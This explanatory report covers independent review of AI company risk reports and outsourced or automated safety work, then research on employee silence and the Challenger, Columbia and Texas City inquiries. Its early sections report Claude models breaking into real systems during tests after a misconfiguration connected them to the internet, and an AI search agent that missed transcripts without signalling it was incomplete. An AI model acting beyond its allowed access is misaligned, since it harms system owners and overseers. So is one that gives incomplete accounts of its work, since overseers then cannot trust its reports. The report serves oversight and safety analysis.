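For the February 2026 report, METR examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the claim if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic had already released the model, but METR's criticism prompted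 the company to plan changes to the report.

In October 2026 METR reviewed a different claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and expressed a lack of confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

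The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version cannot judge how much weight the examples deserve. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and lacked the access that METR's embedded staff now have.

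This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. If limited ability is the main reason misaligned models are not dangerous, that reason weakens with each more capable model, whether or not Anthropic's safeguards improve.

METR went further in November, after looking at about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewing Anthropic's staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR was able to publish this disagreement with the company.

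According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its estimate. The agreement allowed METR to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to speed up AI development, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

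This is a good argument for hiding some details, but a company could just as easily use it to hide something embarrassing. Readers have to trust METR to distinguish legitimate reasons for secrecy from attempts to avoid embarrassment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial conditions, but says its work relies on good relationships with the companies.

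### Contract testers, consultants and raters

Companies also hire outsiders for smaller safety tasks. OpenAI has invited panels of biology experts to test a helpful-only model on scenarios they chose and to rate, in structured surveys, how much it would help a novice. OpenAI reported the results itself in the documents it published at launch. These experts add knowledge that a developer's own staff may lack.

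Meta reported using outside testers for work closer to the core of an evaluator's job. It told the Future of Life Institute that Deloitte and three other organisations had helped with biosecurity, including modelling threats, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Handshake AI tested whether users could get around the model's safeguards, and Scale AI tested whether the model resisted harmful requests. The institute had asked about testers with no financial or governance ties to the company, but Meta had bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025.

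Mistakes in a test can also be harder to see when outsiders build it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests built by the same partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. An in-house team could have made the same error, but with an outside partner, the people who know how the test works and those who know how the model behaves are in different organisations, and each group may assume the other has checked the connection.

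Raters, who score a model's answers so that developers can improve it, have much less standing than evaluators. Some of their work bears on safety because they are the first to see harmful or false answers. In September 2025, Wired reported that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had dismissed more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed the workers and were responsible for their working conditions. Wired also saw documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train a system to rate answers automatically.

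Contract workers can also lose their jobs in large numbers when a client leaves. Sama, an outsourcing firm that labels data and moderates content, dismissed more than 1,000 workers in Kenya after it lost a contract with Meta, according to Transformer. Reports had emerged that Sama's staff were viewing private scenes filmed by Meta's smart glasses. Meta may have objected to the breach of privacy or to the bad publicity, but in either case a worker at another contractor could conclude that everyone can lose their job if a problem becomes public.

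### Software in place of reviewers

Meta is the clearest example of software taking over a decision from people. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and social risks in new features for apps such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Previously, human reviewers had to approve such features before launch. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex ones, but the documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

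Most of these reviews concern ordinary product changes, and human reviewers may have wasted a lot of time on harmless ones. But the software has only the questionnaire answers to go on, and they come from a product team that wants to launch. A human reviewer could ask a question that was not on the form, or talk to an engineer who seemed uneasy. Meta's push to automate also went beyond risk review, and by April 2026 the company was reportedly preparing to lay off about 10% of its staff as it moved towards a more AI-driven workforce.

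OpenAI and Anthropic mainly use software for work that people could not do by hand. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that one of its most capable models reads the full record of what its internal coding agents do, including their reasoning, and alerts staff to suspicious actions. After the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

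In an earlier, smaller search in July, Anthropic used an AI agent to look for transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The agent missed a set of them and gave no sign that its search was incomplete. Anthropic noticed the gap in August because it had to assemble transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization, and it found the fourth incident among the missed transcripts.

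Anthropic has also begun to automate part of the work of judging risk. Its *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed in October, contains a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. Claude can read a long argument quickly, but Anthropic trained it, and the models being assessed are also versions of Claude, so it could share the faults it is supposed to find.

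## Why do employees keep safety concerns to themselves?

A company that outsources or automates some of its testing still depends on its employees to report what they notice. Researchers have mostly studied employees' silence in workplaces such as banks, hospitals and building sites, so their findings apply to AI companies only by analogy. People who keep a concern to themselves usually expect that raising it would hurt them or change nothing.

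### Fear and futility

Morrison and Milliken argued in *Organizational silence* (2000) that in many organisations most employees withhold information about possible problems. Their paper offers a theory rather than new data. In a shorter version, *Sounds of Silence*, they attribute this silence to managers, who often feel threatened by criticism from subordinates and may assume that employees who object are only protecting themselves. Such managers seldom ask for bad news and show annoyance when they get it. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

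That conclusion can be wrong. Colleagues may blame someone's missed promotion on an objection that had nothing to do with it, or decide after a few ignored suggestions that managers ignore every suggestion.

Morrison and Milliken also expected more silence in companies that compete on low costs and in highly competitive industries with shrinking resources, because managers who are anxious about control find dissent more threatening. The largest AI companies compete fiercely, but their revenue has grown quickly, so they fit only half of the second description. A safety team that cannot get the computing power it asks for may fit it better than the company as a whole.

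For evidence on individual decisions, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees whom they had recruited from part-time MBA classes. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with a superior even though they thought it important. The interviewees could give several reasons:

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 interviewees |
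|---|---|
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would make no difference | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing the job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| Worry about harming or embarrassing someone else | 20% |

More people mentioned fear of being labelled or of damaging relationships than fear of punishment. Milliken and colleagues suggest that once someone is labelled a "troublemaker", coworkers can stop trusting them and then stop cooperating, which does lasting damage to the person's work and career. A company could therefore keep a promise never to dismiss anyone for raising a concern and still have employees who keep their concerns to themselves. For example, engineers might stop sharing early results with an evaluator who has held up two launches, and a policy against retaliation would not easily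 cover that.

The sample was small and fairly young, and the interviewees were recalling past events. Most of the concerns they had kept quiet about were also less serious than a safety hazard. The most common were about a colleague's or boss's competence and the way the organisation worked. People may be more willing to speak up when lives are at stake.

*I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, distinguishes "acquiescent" silence, in which people would like to speak but expect no change, from "quiescent" or "defensive" silence, in which they weigh the risks and decide against speaking. The two call for different remedies, since legal protection could help an evaluator who is afraid to speak but would do little for one whose earlier warnings went unanswered.

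Research on psychological safety focuses on fear. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School coined the term "team psychological safety" in 1999, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *In tough times, psychological safety is a requirement, not a luxury*. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they agree with certain statements. A hospital adaptation of Edmondson's original scale covers whether staff can report patient safety mistakes without fear of punishment and whether they feel free to question people with more authority.

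Error reports, like counts of concerns, are hard to interpret because their number depends partly on how willing people are to report. If staff on a hospital ward become more willing to admit mistakes, the ward may record more mistakes even though staff are making fewer.

Edmondson also says that people find it easier to speak up in a difficult situation if they have done so before without suffering for it. If so, psychological safety takes time to build, and a change of manager may undo some of it.

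### Voice and silence have different causes

An employee can show a lot of both voice (speaking up) and silence (withholding ideas or concerns), or little of either. For example, someone may make several suggestions in a meeting but withhold the one that would embarrass the boss. Someone else may say nothing because they have nothing to say.

Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, combined the results of 162 papers to see how closely speaking up (voice) is related to staying silent. The average correlation was only −0.15, where −1 would make them exact opposites. Voice was more strongly related to perceived impact, the belief that one can influence what happens, and silence to a lack of psychological safety. The researchers found the same pattern when they surveyed employees repeatedly over six months. They explain it with two psychological systems,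 one that moves people towards what they want and another that holds them back from threats. A second meta-analysis, *When is silence golden?*, also found that factors such as autonomy explained much of the variation in voice, while factors such as psychological safety explained much of the variation in silence.

A company that cuts or reorganises its safety staff could discourage them from raising concerns in two ways. If safety researchers lose access to senior managers, they may give fewer warnings because they no longer expect to influence anything. If they see an outspoken colleague dismissed, they may start to hold back what they know. Fixing only one of these problems would leave the other, so staff might, for example, report minor problems freely but keep quiet about the worst one.

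These meta-analyses deal with voice in general. In a questionnaire study of safety voice, Sun and colleagues found that employees were more willing to raise hazards if they thought their organisation took safety seriously, partly because they then felt psychologically safer. Sun and colleagues also expect an organisation that prioritises safety to spend more on it. Employees may infer the priority from the spending, so a smaller safety budget could make them less likely to raise concerns even if their own jobs are secure.

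### Accidents that employees do not report

Job insecurity gives people a more personal reason to keep quiet. Tahira Probst, a psychologist who studies how job insecurity affects safety, told a conference that in some studies more than three-quarters of workplace injuries went unreported (Washington State University, *Work, stress and health*, 2013).

*The relationship between job insecurity and accident under-reporting* (Probst, Barbaranelli and Petitta, 2013) compared the number of accidents that employees had experienced over a year with the number they had reported to their company. It covered 786 employees in 24 US organisations and 563 in 20 Italian ones, all in sectors where safety matters a great deal. Among employees who felt secure in their jobs, the two numbers were close. In both countries, the gap widened as insecurity rose. Insecure employees were also more likely to have an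 accident. A company whose employees feel insecure could therefore have more accidents without recording more.

Probst and colleagues asked about both the accidents employees had experienced and those they had reported, so they could distinguish employees who stayed silent from those who had nothing to report. Most counts of reports can't make this distinction. But the link between job insecurity and under-reporting may not be causal, because a badly run workplace might make people worry about their jobs and also make reporting difficult.

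*Workplace Accidents and Workplace Safety* (2017) uses accident statistics from 15 European Union countries between 1995 and 2012. It compares non-fatal workplace accidents, which workers can often hide, with fatal ones, which are much harder to hide, and with road accidents. The analysis suggests that workers are less likely to report a non-fatal accident when unemployment is high. Temporary workers in Italy and Spain also seemed to underreport accidents. Because the unemployment rate does not depend on how any one worker feels about the boss, this evidence avoids one weakness of surveys. But recessions also change which people and firms are working, which could affect the number of accidents as well as how many are reported.

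An experienced AI researcher can probably find another job more easily than a factory worker in a recession, so fear of unemployment may be less of a reason to stay silent. But silence is easier for the researcher in another way, because a researcher can dismiss an odd test result as probably nothing, while an injured worker knows that an accident happened.

### Does job insecurity reduce voice?

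The evidence that job insecurity discourages employees from speaking up is much less consistent than the evidence on unreported accidents. *Voice and silence as immediate consequences of job insecurity*, by Breevaart, Lopez Bohle and colleagues, cites two earlier studies in which insecure employees spoke up less, one in which they spoke up more, and one that found no direct relationship. Insecure employees might speak up more because they want to prove their worth, or less because they feel the organisation has let them down.

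Breevaart and colleagues asked 97 employees in Chile, all part-time MBA students, to fill in a questionnaire each Friday for five weeks. It asked whether they had worried about losing their job, suggested ideas for change (voice) or withheld ideas from their boss (silence). It also asked how far their work had met their needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others. Greater job insecurity was associated with less satisfaction of these needs, which was associated with less voice and more silence. Through its link with these needs, a one-standard-deviation increase in insecurity predicted a drop of 0.18 standard deviations in voice and a rise of 0.14 in silence.

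These indirect effects are small, and they were no longer significant when the model also allowed for a direct relationship between insecurity and voice or silence. That direct relationship was not significant either. In a separate analysis, though, insecurity in one week predicted lower need satisfaction the next week, and then less voice and more silence the week after.

*Do workers speak up when feeling job insecure?*, by Rho, Riordan and colleagues, used a 2020 survey of a representative sample of workers in Illinois and Michigan. It found no significant association overall between job insecurity and speaking up. Among workers in nonstandard employment, however, those who felt insecure spoke up less than those who felt secure.

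Part of the disagreement may come from treating different kinds of job insecurity as the same. *Behavioral Reactions to Job Insecurity Climate Perceptions* (Yüce-Selvi, Sümer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 245 employees in Türkiye and separated the fear of losing a job from the fear of losing valued parts of it, such as pay or career opportunities. Fear of losing the job had almost no relationship with voice (a standardised coefficient of −0.03), while fear of losing valued parts of it was associated with noticeably less voice (−0.30).

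That distinction matters for AI companies because OpenAI mostly reassigned its safety staff rather than laying them off. A researcher who expects to keep a salary but lose an interesting project or the chance of promotion may still speak up less. But the employees in Türkiye only said what they would do if they felt insecure, and the speaking up was mainly cooperative, such as working out a solution with a supervisor.

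*A Meta-Analysis of Job Insecurity and Employee Performance* found that job insecurity was associated with worse performance on several measures, including safety, but not creativity. *Moving on Up Now?* (2025), which combines 237 studies, links insecurity to higher turnover. Surveys of current staff miss people who have already left, so they may be a poor guide to what the company has lost.

Job insecurity may matter less to whether employees raise safety concerns than the conditions around it. In *Speaking up under constraints*, Jia, Zhai and colleagues (2026) surveyed 240 young construction workers in China about whether they spoke up about safety, for instance by telling a supervisor when they noticed a hazard. Job insecurity was about as common among those who spoke up often as among those who seldom did. Two combinations of conditions usually accompanied frequent speaking up. Both included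 psychological safety, control over one's own work, and skill in dealing with people, and one also included job insecurity and a belief that speaking up would have bad consequences for the worker. Few workers fitted only the combination that included insecurity, so it shows that insecure people can speak up, but not that they often do.

One-time surveys, like those by Yüce-Selvi and colleagues and Jia and colleagues, cannot show that insecurity causes silence. Repeated surveys are better because they show which change came first and can compare the same person in good and bad weeks. Even then, a quarrel with a manager could make someone insecure one week and quiet the next, without the insecurity causing the silence.

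These studies of speaking up leave open whether a particular layoff would make employees less likely to raise concerns. None of them followed similar offices before and after a cut that affected only some of the offices, for reasons unrelated to safety. Researchers could also randomly assign people to read about a company with or without layoffs and ask whether they would report a hazard there, but this would be a weaker test because people may not do what they say they would.

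### The people who remain after a layoff

Unlike employees who only fear a layoff, those who have survived one have seen who lost their jobs. If the company dismissed its most outspoken people, the remaining employees may become more reluctant to raise concerns, even if management did not intend this. They have less reason to connect the dismissals with anything their former colleagues said if the company closed a whole office.

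Milliken and colleagues interviewed a man whose employer, a financial services firm, had phased out a co-worker without explaining why. He felt a moral duty to speak to the co-worker's bosses and got on well with them, but he did nothing because he feared being fired or falling out of favour. This is a single case, and his concern was about fairness rather than safety, but it suggests that an unexplained departure can deter even someone with good access to management from speaking up.

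Yüce-Selvi and colleagues also asked employees whether many of their colleagues were worried about losing their jobs. This had no significant relationship with voice once the researchers accounted for each person's own insecurity. It was associated with more of what they call loyalty (0.31), which they measured partly by asking whether people would trust the organisation to solve the problem without their help. In a safety team, that attitude could have much the same result as silence, because everyone would assume that somebody else was dealing with the hazard.

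Layoffs can also leave the remaining staff with too much work. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a meta-analysis of 84 studies covering 34,975 people, found that those who kept silent more and spoke up less tended to be more burned out (a correlation of 0.36). Exhausted people may lack the energy to argue for a concern, but keeping a worry to oneself can also be exhausting, so burnout and silence may each contribute to the other. If overwork is part of the cause, staff could remain quieter than before the layoffs even if the company promised no more of them.

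### Hospitals during the pandemic

Severe staff shortages do not always lower psychological safety much. *Psychological Safety as an Enduring Resource Amid Constraints* (Bahadurzada, Edmondson and Kerrissey, 2024) followed 27,240 employees of a large US health system who answered surveys in both May 2019 and May 2021. In the second survey, more than a year into the COVID-19 pandemic, only 46% agreed that their team had enough staff, but average psychological safety had fallen only from 4.15 to 4.11 on a five-point scale. Two of the four statements used to measure it were about feeling free to raise workplace safety concerns and to report mistakes without punishment.

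Employees who had felt psychologically safer in 2019 were less burned out in 2021 and more inclined to stay. Earlier psychological safety also weakened the link between poor tools and burnout, but it did not significantly weaken the link between short staffing and burnout. Bahadurzada and colleagues suggest that psychological safety may help people work around missing equipment creatively but cannot make up for extreme overwork. If a company cuts its safety staff, psychological safety may therefore not protect those who remain from burnout caused by overwork.

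The study measured burnout and the wish to stay, not how often people raised concerns. It also left out anyone who had quit before the second survey, and those people may have felt less safe. The hospitals' managers had not chosen the pandemic, and a hospital short of nurses has good reason to keep the ones it has. By contrast, an AI company that cuts its safety team to save money or launch sooner signals its priorities to the remaining staff, and may also make them worry about their own jobs. The hospital results show that people can feel free to speak in an understaffed workplace, but the results are weaker evidence about a shortage that management chose.

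### How the losses combine

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how job cuts and silence could reinforce each other. It assumes that each person notices hazards and decides whether to report them independently of the others.

Suppose that ten people each have a probability *p* = 0.3 of noticing a hazard, and that anyone who notices it reports it with probability *q* = 0.5. Each person then has a probability of *pq* = 0.15 of reporting it. The probability that nobody does is (1 − 0.15)^10, or about 0.20, so the probability of at least one report is about 0.80. For *n* people, this probability is 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*.

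If the company cuts the group to five, the probability of at least one report falls to 0.56. If the cut also halves the willingness of those who remain to report what they notice, it falls to 0.32. Halving willingness in the original group of ten would have done about as much damage as halving its size:

| People | Chance of reporting a noticed hazard | At least one report, if people notice independently | At least one report, if everyone notices or nobody does |
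|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

The last column shows the effect of a completely shared blind spot. If all ten people have the same training and rely on the same test, they may all see the hazard or all miss it. The chance of a report can never exceed 0.30, however many people the company employs, because everyone misses the hazard in the other 70% of cases. Cutting such a team from ten to five makes almost no difference to the chance of a warning, but the larger team gave less protection than its size suggested. Real teams probably fall somewhere between the two columns.

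People can also share a reluctance to speak. Of the 34 people who told Milliken and colleagues about an issue they had felt unable to raise, 26 said colleagues knew about it and felt uncomfortable raising it too. Suppose the ten people notice hazards independently but share a manager, whose reputation has a 50% chance of keeping them all silent and otherwise silences none of them. The probability of at least one report is then about 0.49 instead of 0.80. Hiring more people under the same manager could never raise it above 0.50, but adding one person with a different manager might.

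## What happened to warnings when other industries cut safety staff and budgets?

NASA reduced the staff who checked the safety of its space shuttles before it lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Amoco and then BP cut spending at the Texas City oil refinery for years before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. People had warned of danger in all three cases. Official inquiries later traced what happened to some of those warnings, which employee surveys cannot do.

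The inquiries found good evidence that cuts left fewer people to notice problems and weakened those who were supposed to pass on or act on warnings. There is less evidence that cuts made employees unwilling to speak up, and it comes mainly from BP. None of the inquiries could prove that the accident it investigated would not have happened without the cuts.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, made the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center.

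Thiokol's engineers had discussed problems with the joints for years, according to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre. The night before the launch, they warned Marshall that cold weather could freeze the O-rings and cause a disaster. Thiokol's executives and Marshall's project managers rejected calls for a delay. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, found that NASA had required the contractor to prove that launching was unsafe, when it should have required proof that it was safe. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the people who made the final decision would have launched if they had known all the facts.

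Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference between Thiokol and Marshall, and none sat on the team that made key decisions during the countdown. NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency but had a staff of only 20. Only two of them worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of their time and the other for a tenth. Marshall's safety workforce was shrinking as the number of flights rose, and its safety office reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware that the office checked.

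The remaining safety staff missed a clear pattern. Engineers had found only one O-ring problem in the boosters' main joints during the first nine flights, but more than half the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, had one. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, told the commission that NASA already had the data and that it "just jumps off the page at you" once assembled.

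Someone who had studied the pattern of O-ring damage might also have found its likely cause. NASA had raised the pressure it used to test the joints for leaks, and the higher pressure sometimes blew holes in the protective putty, giving hot gas a path to the O-rings. But project managers told Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, that the higher pressure would reduce the damage, and Moore did not pursue the matter.

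Warnings also often failed to reach managers outside Marshall. Until 1983, the centre had to report all problems with flight-critical hardware to the shuttle programme's managers at Johnson Space Center. NASA then narrowed the rule so much that those managers no longer heard about most of Marshall's safety problems. In 1984 and 1985, only one copy of Marshall's monthly problem list went to Johnson, addressed to an engineer in flight control. After one flight badly damaged an O-ring, Marshall placed a formal restriction on the next six launches without telling the programme's managers elsewhere.

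Staff cuts explain only some of these failures. The new reporting rule would have stopped warnings from reaching Johnson even if Marshall had kept all its safety staff. The commission traced the cuts to a belief that the shuttle had become routine after NASA declared it "operational" in 1982. The official who proposed the new rule gave a similar reason for it.

The commission documented the staff reductions, the missing analysis and the absence of safety staff from the launch decision. It inferred that a properly staffed safety organisation "might well have avoided" the communication failures. This is plausible for the O-ring pattern, which a few people with the records could have found. It is less certain for the night before the launch, when managers heard the engineers' objections and rejected them. Despite its title, the commission's chapter on these failures, "The Silent Safety Program",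 offers no evidence that safety staff had seen the danger and kept quiet.

### Columbia

After Challenger, the Rogers Commission recommended a central office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Each space flight centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director.

The shuttle programme then lost much of its money. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) estimates that its budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, compared with 13% for NASA as a whole. One reason was that the government made NASA cover cost overruns on the International Space Station from its budget for human space flight, and the shuttle was the only other large programme in that budget. NASA saved money mainly by employing fewer people:

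| People working on the shuttle | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| Of these, at headquarters | 120 | 12 | −90% |
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| Total | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |

NASA's own staff shrank fastest. For each NASA employee on the programme, there were about seven contract workers in 1993 and nine in 2002.

In 1996, NASA gave much of the shuttle's operation to United Space Alliance, a company owned by NASA's two main shuttle operations contractors. The company took over many inspections, including safety inspections, that NASA employees had carried out. It had to meet safety conditions before it could earn any performance fee, but it kept 35% of any cost savings. NASA could still audit the work and still decided whether each shuttle would fly.

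Before the change, NASA managed 86 shuttle contracts with 56 firms. An advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, argued that this arrangement blurred responsibility. The committee also called the shuttle "mature and reliable" and recommended less NASA oversight and a smaller safety organisation. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel replied in May 1995 that the assumption of maturity "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps".

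Others objected openly. José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton that NASA was removing a system in which government and contractor engineers checked each other's work. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle programme at headquarters, resigned after failing to stop NASA from moving the programme's management back to Johnson Space Center. Kennedy's director, Roy Bridges, threatened to resign unless NASA reversed staff cuts, particularly those affecting safety.

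These people evidently spoke up, but others may not have. Garcia wrote that anyone without a hidden agenda or "fear of losing his job" would admit that the plan affected safety. This is one engineer's opinion and doesn't show how many of his colleagues kept quiet. NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, had also given them a reason to think that objecting was pointless. In 1994 he told an audience that claims that budget cuts would affect shuttle safety were "a bunch of crap".

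Goldin had some evidence for this view. An outside review in 1994 found that the early cuts had come mainly from greater efficiency and had not significantly affected the programme's basic capabilities. An internal review then concluded that NASA could safely remove another 5,900 people. But by early 2000, further studies had convinced NASA's leaders that the cuts had gone too far, leaving skill gaps and an overworked core staff. The warnings about staffing eventually worked, and NASA stopped shrinking its workforce and began hiring about five years after Garcia's letter.

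About a minute after Columbia's last launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The damage let in superheated air on the way back to Earth, and the shuttle broke up. The news article *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* describes the investigation board's account of the flight as one of missed signals and botched requests for images. Some people at NASA were therefore concerned enough to seek more information while the crew was still in orbit. NASA mishandled their concern as it passed through the organisation, so a shortage of people to notice the problem cannot fully explain the accident.

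The Columbia Accident Investigation Board was confident that management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam. It was more cautious about money, writing in the introduction to its report that the accident was "likely related in some degree" to NASA's budgets, history and culture, as well as to politics, without specifying how much the budgets contributed. Board member John Logsdon was blunter. Warwick, writing for FlightGlobal, quotes him as saying that the cuts left "too little margin" and that NASA was wrong to hand operations to a contractor and reduce its safety oversight. IFPTE, a union representing NASA engineers, also blamed budget cuts, downsizing and outsourcing, but its members had jobs at stake.

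### Texas City

BP acquired the Texas City refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1999. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting part of the refinery after maintenance overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The gauge showed about 8 feet of liquid when the tower held 158 feet, and a separate alarm failed. Liquid shot out of a tall stack and caught fire. The explosion killed 15 contract workers in and around nearby trailers and injured 180 people.

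According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the refinery's fixed costs fell by 52% and its maintenance spending by 41% between 1992 and 1999. Fixed costs fell by about 23% in one of those years, after BP told its newly merged refineries to cut 25%. The central training department shrank from 28 people to eight.

Staff cuts also left one person with too much to watch. BP combined two control-room jobs in 1999 and later added a third unit to the same operator's work. Running all three units normally took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, but on the day of the explosion the operator also had to manage the restart. It was the operator's 29th consecutive day of 12-hour shifts. For more than three hours, liquid flowed into the tower and none flowed out, which the operator missed. The two readings that would have revealed the problem were on separate screens,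 so a second operator might well have noticed it.

Staff had asked for that second operator. Internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 recommended two people in the control room for start-ups, and a supervisor emailed managers about the problem five months before the explosion. BP provided a second operator only during certain start-ups.

Senior managers had received broader warnings too. In 2002, a study that BP had commissioned reported serious concerns about a possible major accident. Late in 2004, consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112 people and found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Three workers had died at the refinery that year. BP's executives still asked for a 25% cut in capital spending for 2005, and the refinery's head won back less than half of the money.

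Texas City also provides direct evidence that staff did not report safety problems. In a business plan dated eight days before the explosion, managers listed as a safety risk that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". After a fire in 2004, a BP investigation team had concluded that "bad news is not encouraged". The release system that failed in 2005 had been involved in eight earlier incidents, and BP's databases contained no record of three of them. In more than three-quarters of start-ups over five years, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of the gauge, and operators had not reported it. Fear may not explain this last omission, because operators may have come to see the high level as normal.

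It is harder to say whether the cuts caused the silence. Employees told Telos they felt blamed when they were hurt, and in 2004 the refinery's head had announced greater use of punishment to create a "culture of discipline". Both could have discouraged reporting even at a well-funded refinery. Employees also had reason to think reporting would achieve nothing. Managers had left dangerous conditions in place to avoid shutting a unit down, and by the end of 2004 the refinery had completed only a third of the actions recommended in its incident investigations.

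Two BP documents link cost cutting more directly to staff keeping quiet. A 2002 internal analysis described a culture at Texas City of accepting cost reductions without challenge and not raising concerns when they made operations less safe. A 2004 paper by Broadribb and others, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes, reviewed accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland and concluded that cost pressures had stopped staff "from asking the right questions; eventually staff stopped asking". Both findings are the investigators' judgements, and neither document compared how often staff raised concerns before and after the cuts.

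The evidence is stronger that BP had weakened the position of the people who were supposed to listen to warnings. After the merger, BP dismantled Amoco's central safety organisation, which had reported to a senior executive. The successors to Amoco's process safety specialists, who worked to prevent fires, explosions and leaks, no longer reported to the refinery's senior leaders. Staff combined safety reports from different sites before sending them to more senior managers, and the 2004 report to BP's chief executive left out the three deaths and three major accidents at Texas City.

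BP's executives also judged safety mainly by the wrong measure, the injury rate, which counts events such as falls and cuts but leaves out deaths. In July 2004, the Texas City refinery reported its best injury rate ever. One executive said that BP had considered intervening further there but held back because the rate had improved. Half of the refinery's bonus depended on cost measures and a tenth on safety, which was measured only by the injury rate.

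The Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting had left BP's refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe. A BP spokesperson disagreed, telling EHS Today that the company's own investigation had not identified budget decisions as root causes. In that investigation, BP blamed local managers for tolerating risks but found no evidence that anyone had consciously put others in danger, according to CBS News.

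The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel after its chair, former Secretary of State James Baker, examined safety at BP's five US refineries. The panel said that BP had not always provided adequate resources, but that the panel lacked enough information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money. The panel is sometimes cited in BP's defense. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported that it had found no evidence that BP intentionally scrimped on safety to cut costs, which is a stronger claim than the panel made. The panel was not trying to find the cause of the explosion, and a budget cut can make a refinery more dangerous even if nobody intends it to.

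BP could have learned more about the effects of its cuts before making them. It had a procedure for reviewing changes to equipment and staffing, and used it when giving control-room operators extra duties. It did not formally review how its wider budget cuts and reorganisations would affect safety, and US process safety rules did not require it to. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called for such reviews to become mandatory when it announced its report.

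### Cuts that did not end in disaster

Inquiries into disasters are a biased sample because they leave out budget cuts that caused no accident. The Baker panel's comparison of five BP refineries reduces this problem a little. The panel found a very open and trusting environment at Cherry Point and a generally open one at Carson, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. Pressure from BP's headquarters therefore did not make every refinery equally closed. The head of one BP refinery considered the 25% cut of 1999 unsafe and refused to carry it out in full, so local managers had some power to resist.

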